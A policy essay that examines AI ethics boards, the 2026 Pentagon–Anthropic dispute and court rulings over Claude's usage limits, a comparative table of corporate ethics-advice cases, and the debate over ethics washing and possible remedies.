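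On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second implied that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense.

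Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin later cited this email as a reason to doubt that officials really saw the company as a saboteur.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., can review decisions under it.

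Lin blocked the first designation on March 26, but on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the second, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

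On August 27, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused the 2010 law. She relied heavily on the fact that Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model or shut it down once it is running on a military system, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she did not accept that it could punish Anthropic. Anthropic said it was pleased and wanted to work productively with the government, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

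The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but noted that it shapes Claude's behavior when training each new version and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

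Every AI developer shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading Anthropic differed mainly in its willingness to refuse. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk being labeled a security risk. The majority would answer that the military cannot plan a war around a supplier's possible objections. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to call this one a security risk.

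The two rulings concern different laws, so neither cancels the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed similar pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

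The Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's tools, though it missed its own 180-day deadline, which fell around the start of September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that month that the move was nearly complete. By October 5 the military had stopped using the tools and had moved the intelligence analysis it did with Claude on the Maven system to other models, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The rest of the government has been less consistent. Agencies discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyber defense in the spring. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist in September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

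Lin's account of the negotiations mentions Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but not the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company's directors may have backed the refusal, but there is no public record of advice from the trust. The two limits are not known to have stopped any military operation, and Anthropic could not have detected a violation.

### Speed and reach

| Pressure | Time to a decision | What stopped | What continued |
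|---|---|---|---|
| Protests over police violence | 14 to 17 days after Floyd's death | Sales to American police by three large companies | Sales by specialist firms |
| Press investigation and staff protest | 50 days after the article | Some Microsoft services to one Israeli unit | Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military |
| Pentagon demand to Anthropic | 3 days from ultimatum to ban; about 7 months to stop using Claude | The Pentagon's use of Claude | Anthropic's refusal to drop its two limits |

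Each of these pressures had been building for longer than the intervals suggest. Critics had spent two years gathering evidence about face recognition before the protests, Microsoft's employees had been causing problems for the company for months, and the Pentagon had been negotiating since the previous fall. In the first two cases, a sudden event made it harder for executives to keep defending a position they had held for some time.

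The government wanted Claude without the two limits. It acted fastest and did the most damage, but it ended up without Claude at all. It may have had more success with other companies, since Google accepted similar terms for classified work two months after the ban.

Contract terms worked differently for Microsoft and Anthropic, partly because Microsoft had more bargaining power. Microsoft could enforce its ban on mass surveillance against Unit 8200, a single unit of a foreign military, at little cost to its business. Anthropic's customer, the Pentagon, could threaten the company's sales to every federal agency and defense contractor. A written limit on use is therefore most likely to hold when the supplier can afford to lose the customer. Even then, the customer may find another supplier, as American police, Unit 8200 and the Pentagon all could.

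## How the cases compare, and the charge of ethics washing

The table compares the cases on the five questions. The rival explanations column covers the fourth, whether the organization would have changed course anyway. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

| Case | Plan before the advice? | Advice to change it? | Change of course? | Strongest rival explanation | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
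| Navy research on robot ethics, from 2008 | General plans for more robots | Yes, but nothing to cancel | None known in the field | — | — |
| Pentagon AI principles, 2019–2020 | To adopt some principles | Yes | Adopted after editing | The department's AI strategy already promised them | Still policy |
| X-ray software for the Pentagon | Software in development | General questions only | Extra tests | Normal care in medical testing | Not known |
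| British AI principles, 2021–2022 | Full draft | Yes | Some wording | Officials had the same doubts | Panel since replaced |
| French opinions, 2020–2021 | No program at stake | Limits on future ones | None known | Government had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons | — |
| DeepMind's first board, from 2014 | None known | None known | None known | — | — |
| DeepMind Health and Google, 2018 | Separate health unit | Strengthen the separation | No, the team moved into Google | — | — |
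| Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Project Maven contract | None known | Contract ended, pledge made | Staff protest | Pledge dropped in 2025 |
| Google's ATEAC, 2019 | — | Never met | — | — | — |
| Axon: face matching, 2019 | Under consideration | Yes | Promised not to sell it | Poor accuracy | Until a 2025 trial |
| Axon: social media tool, 2020 | Tool already built | Yes | Disconnected or discontinued | Possible lack of demand | Not known |
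| Axon: plate readers, 2019–2020 | Yes | Add safeguards | Nearly all adopted | Axon proposed some itself | Police can change settings |
| Axon: Taser drone, 2021–2022 | Yes | Yes, by 8 votes to 4 | Paused after a public dispute | Public criticism | No, research continued |
| Microsoft: face recognition for police patrols, 2018 | Customer's request | Yes | Refused | Customer may have backed out | Yes, widened in 2020 |
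| Microsoft: synthetic voices, 2021 | Product in development | Yes | Sold with limits | Fear of a deepfake scandal | Similar check in 2024 |
| Google: AI for lending, 2020 | Deal under discussion | Yes | Refused | Discrimination law | Meant to be temporary |
| IBM: fever and mask checks, 2020 | Client's request | Yes | Refused | Doubts about the business | IBM soon dropped the service |
| OpenAI: adult mode, 2026 | Announced | Yes | Postponed | Faulty age checks | Still planned in March |
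| OpenAI: two delayed models, by May 2026 | Release | Yes | Delayed | Too little is public | Not known |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | October launch | Not known | Shelved | Business caution | Later version out in November |
| Anthropic: pause commitments, 2026 | Existing policy | Trust's advice not public | Commitments dropped | Competition | Yes |
| Meta: context in appeals, 2021–2023 | No such option | Yes | Option added | New European law | Extended to all content rules |
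| IBM, Amazon, Microsoft: police face recognition, 2020 | Sales allowed | None public | Sales stopped or ruled out | Street protests | Mostly |
| Microsoft: Unit 8200, 2025 | Active customer | None known | Some services cut | Press investigation | Through 2025 |
| Pentagon: Claude, 2026 | In use | None known | Stopped using it | Contract dispute | Yes |

In 13 of the 25 rows, an ethics body asked for a change and the organization made at least part of it or delayed a product. Twelve of those rows have another plausible explanation for the outcome. In the remaining row, on OpenAI's two delayed models, too little is public to suggest one. In four other rows, the pressure came from employees, protesters, journalists or a customer. These counts are not success rates, because companies supplied most of the evidence about their own committees, and refusals that were never made public are missing.

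### How advice failed

Six kinds of failure stand out:

- The body never met. Google dissolved ATEAC before its first meeting.
- The organization bypassed the body. Axon announced Taser drones for schools, a use its board had never reviewed.
- The body saw only part of the plan. The British panel discussed targeting software, but its minutes do not mention the targeting network that the government was building.
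- The advice was too general to apply. In four of ten Pentagon projects that government auditors surveyed, no requirement matched the Responsible AI tenets, as EconoTimes reported.
- The body lacked staff. Most posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI office were empty, as Oliverio reported.
- The organization later reversed the result. Axon's promise on face matching gave way to the trial in Edmonton.

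Organizations also reject clear advice, as DeepMind did when it moved its health team into Google. Reversals aren't limited to boards, since Google also dropped the weapons pledge its staff had won. Failing to translate general advice into practice can matter a good deal, because the surveyed Pentagon projects included weapons for recognizing targets and defeating camouflage, according to NPR.

### What the successes share

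The better results mostly came from people who examined a specific product before customers had it. Axon's board saw the plate reader months before its announcement, and Microsoft's reviewers spent more than two years on the voice software. Schuett and colleagues write that an internal committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes. Meta's board asked for the appeals option after a mistake in a product already in use, but its request was just as specific.

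Early review gives a product team time to act. Ahlawat and colleagues found that at companies with established release procedures, ethics staff separated the fixes a team had to make before launch from those that could wait. Senior leaders sometimes read the paperwork closely enough to flag data that looked cherry-picked. But one participant, whose team had added a fairness measure to the company's standard testing software, said that "having people take action on it is another" matter.

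Axon's first board and Meta's Oversight Board could both publish their advice, which gave the companies a reason to answer it and made the boards' successes easier to find. Apple barred its philosopher in residence, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, according to Bietti (2021) in *Technology Ethics in Action*. If Cohen changed a product, outsiders would probably never know. Publication may therefore look more effective than it is, because the comparison leaves out whatever was achieved by advisers who couldn't speak publicly.

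Many of the successful requests also required only small concessions. Axon gave up a minor tool, and Meta added an option to a form. Google's refusal of lending deals is the main exception, since it kept the company out of a large market.

### The dispute over ethics washing

Before Google announced ATEAC, which he later called an example of ethics washing, Ben Wagner had described ethics as the new form of industry self-regulation in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018). He wrote that it attracted governments that could not or would not write rules. He also recalled a member of DeepMind's ethics team who kept stressing how ethically the company behaved while blaming the British government for the Royal Free data scandal.

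Wagner mainly criticized the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply apply the charter. He argued that voluntary guidelines turn existing rights into "potential" ones because nobody can enforce the guidelines in court. The Commission had threatened stricter rules without saying when it would impose them, so it would probably act only after frequent and public violations. That would give anyone who wanted a binding right a perverse reason to hope for more violations.

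The philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the Commission's expert group that drafted those guidelines, with the task of developing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. In slides from March 2019, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 company members and only four philosophers among the group's 52 members. He defined ethics washing as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. By then the guidelines no longer had any non-negotiable red lines. Another member, Ursula Pachl, said that the head of the industry lobby Digitaleurope had got the term removed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. The lobbyist declined to comment.

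Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that were cut. In the United States, Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in an AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab, made a similar charge. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* quotes him as saying that talk of "ethical AI" was "aligned strategically" with an effort to avoid enforceable restrictions.

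In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best in the world on the subject. He wanted more work on ethics, with industry no longer in charge of it. His slides proposed spending 12.5 percent of the investment under discussion on a European ethics center and a network of universities.

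The EU passed a binding AI Act in 2024 that bans some uses outright, which disappointed any companies that hoped guidelines would replace law in Europe. The guidelines may still have given them more time before binding rules arrived. Two ethicists from the group were also frustrated by the Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI, an early step toward the act. They complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

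Bietti accepts much of this criticism but thinks some critics wrongly dismiss ethics as a feeble alternative to law or justice. Bietti calls this "ethics bashing". Laws rest on moral judgments too, and critics make a moral judgment themselves when they accuse a company of washing its reputation.

This argument defends moral philosophy but gives little support to company boards. Bietti thinks most corporate ethics work does little good, because the company pays for it and sets its scope. A reviewer may be allowed to ask whether face recognition works equally well on Black and white faces, but not whether the police should have it at all. Even useful work can do harm if it reassures the public about a policy people should still contest.

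Bietti claims that a company's ethics body can hardly initiate red lines in areas such as credit scoring and policing. The cases in the table show that this is too strong. Google's committee turned down all lending deals in 2020, and Axon's board advised against face matching in 2019, though neither restriction was permanent. Bietti also argued that Meta's Oversight Board would shield the company from regulation, but the EU regulated Meta anyway. Bietti's worry that the board would divert attention from the software that ranks posts has held up better, because the board's binding power does not cover how widely Meta spreads a post.

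*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't require bad faith. It draws on interviews with 17 people, nearly all with some responsibility for ethics, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. Companies created these jobs largely in response to outside criticism, but the people in them had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that its own talented staff are the best judges of ethical problems, that technical tools can solve those problems, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. Under these conditions, an objection to surveillance can easily become a checklist that an engineer completes without delaying the launch.

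Metcalf and colleagues see no reason to doubt that people in these companies want to do good work, but they worry that orderly procedures can make danger seem normal. They compare this with the Challenger space shuttle disaster. NASA's engineers and managers had followed their risk procedures and kept treating signs of trouble as acceptable. OpenAI's decision to keep testing before the Hugging Face attack looks similar. Metcalf and colleagues also point out that companies rarely discuss products they chose not to launch. As a result, companies copy one another's responses to scandals and learn little from one another's good decisions.

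Harcourt (2026) warns in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticizing AI can itself become a way for people to avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody.

### Telling washing from decoupling

Critics mean different things by "ethics washing." Metzinger defines it by its purpose, which is to put off regulation. Ali and colleagues quote a definition based on insincerity, "fabricating or exaggerating" an interest in fair AI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* puts more weight on whether ethics constrains decisions. Under Metzinger's definition, a board could improve several products and still be ethics washing if the company created it to head off a law, while a sincere board that achieved nothing would not be.

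The best evidence of purpose would be documents from before the board existed, such as a plan to cite the future board when lobbying against a bill. An email with instructions for staff to keep a product away from the board would also be strong evidence. Without documents, one can look at how the company behaved when the board became inconvenient. When decoupling is unintentional, leaders usually expect the policy to work, staff complain that they lack time or authority, and somebody tries to fix the gap after finding it.

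The EU expert group comes closest to showing intent, because participants said industry members demanded that particular limits be removed. Bietti cites one account in which they insisted that the words "red lines" not appear anywhere in the document. This does not prove intent, since a lobbyist may honestly think a ban is unwise.

Nothing comparable has surfaced about the boards in the table. Google created ATEAC after a period of bad publicity, as one would expect of ethics washing, but the council gave no advice for Google to ignore. The charge fits Axon poorly, because a company that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to let outsiders study an unannounced weapon for more than a year and vote on it. The board's reports later disappeared from Axon's website, which fits the charge better, although documents also disappear from websites for ordinary reasons.

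The Pentagon provides the clearest evidence of decoupling without intent. Its working council lapsed because officials were busy, and the department agreed to repairs when auditors proposed them. Officials told GAO that the department's Responsible AI division was meant to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing, and to streamline policy and regulatory barriers. This was not deceptive, but it made one small office responsible for both checking projects and hurrying them along.

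Since January 2026, the charge of ethics washing has fit the Pentagon less well, because Secretary Hegseth openly rejected the older idea of responsible AI rather than pretending to keep it. Google also removed its weapons pledge publicly, but it is harder to say whether Hassabis's assurance to staff that the principles had not changed was ethics washing.

### Testing the remedies

Wagner proposed six minimum tests for an ethics program:

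1. It involves everyone with a stake, early and regularly.
2. It has independent outside oversight, which need not be public.
3. It is open about why it reached its decisions.
4. It has a stable list of standards and can justify choosing them.
5. It does not use ethics as a substitute for human rights.
6. It explains what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

Axon's first board did fairly well on the tests for outside oversight and published reasons, but Axon still bypassed it. None of the six tests requires a company to wait for its board's answer.

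A binding vote would have changed at least one case in the table, since Axon's board voted against the police drone pilot. OpenAI's safety committee has binding power and says it has used it. But a veto does little if the body sees a plan too late, as happened with Axon's school drones. A veto also isn't always necessary, since Meta was free to reject the recommendation that led to its appeals option, which is among the best-supported product changes in the table. A veto could backfire if managers responded by showing the body their ideas later.

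Publishing advice would help most with the British panel, OpenAI's council on well-being and the internal committees, because outsiders can seldom compare their advice with the result. The council's objections to adult mode became public through the press. Publishing has few drawbacks, and an organization could delay it until launch to protect trade secrets. But it did not stop DeepMind from moving its health team into Google, so its main benefit may be that people can see when an organization rejects advice.

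The literature supports independent funding more strongly than the cases in the table do. Bietti argues that companies should not be the main funders of the people who judge them. Metzinger told university leaders that technology firms pay for academic ethics to create an illusion of action, according to Times Higher Education. Yet the table includes no case of an outside body losing its funding because of unwelcome advice. DeepMind Health's reviewers lost their role through a reorganization. Funding may matter more at an earlier stage, by influencing who gets invited and which questions they think are worth asking, and a comparison of decisions would not show that influence.

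One point in favor of legal duties is that they appear in the table mainly as rival explanations for successes, such as Google's refusal of lending deals and Meta's change to appeals. Another is that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statute.

But companies can also formally comply with laws without changing what they do. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research on data privacy in which companies met legal requirements with extensive paperwork that did little to protect consumers. Governments can also use laws to oppose restraint, as when the Pentagon used a supply chain statute against Anthropic for keeping its two limits.

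The failures suggest that companies should have a fairly modest legal duty to show their ethics body each high-risk product before launch, with the full plan for its use, and to respond publicly to its advice. Meta already responds to its board under a voluntary version of this duty. The duty would have made it much harder for Axon to announce the school drones without consulting its board, but it would not have stopped the company from rejecting the advice or returning to the idea a year later.
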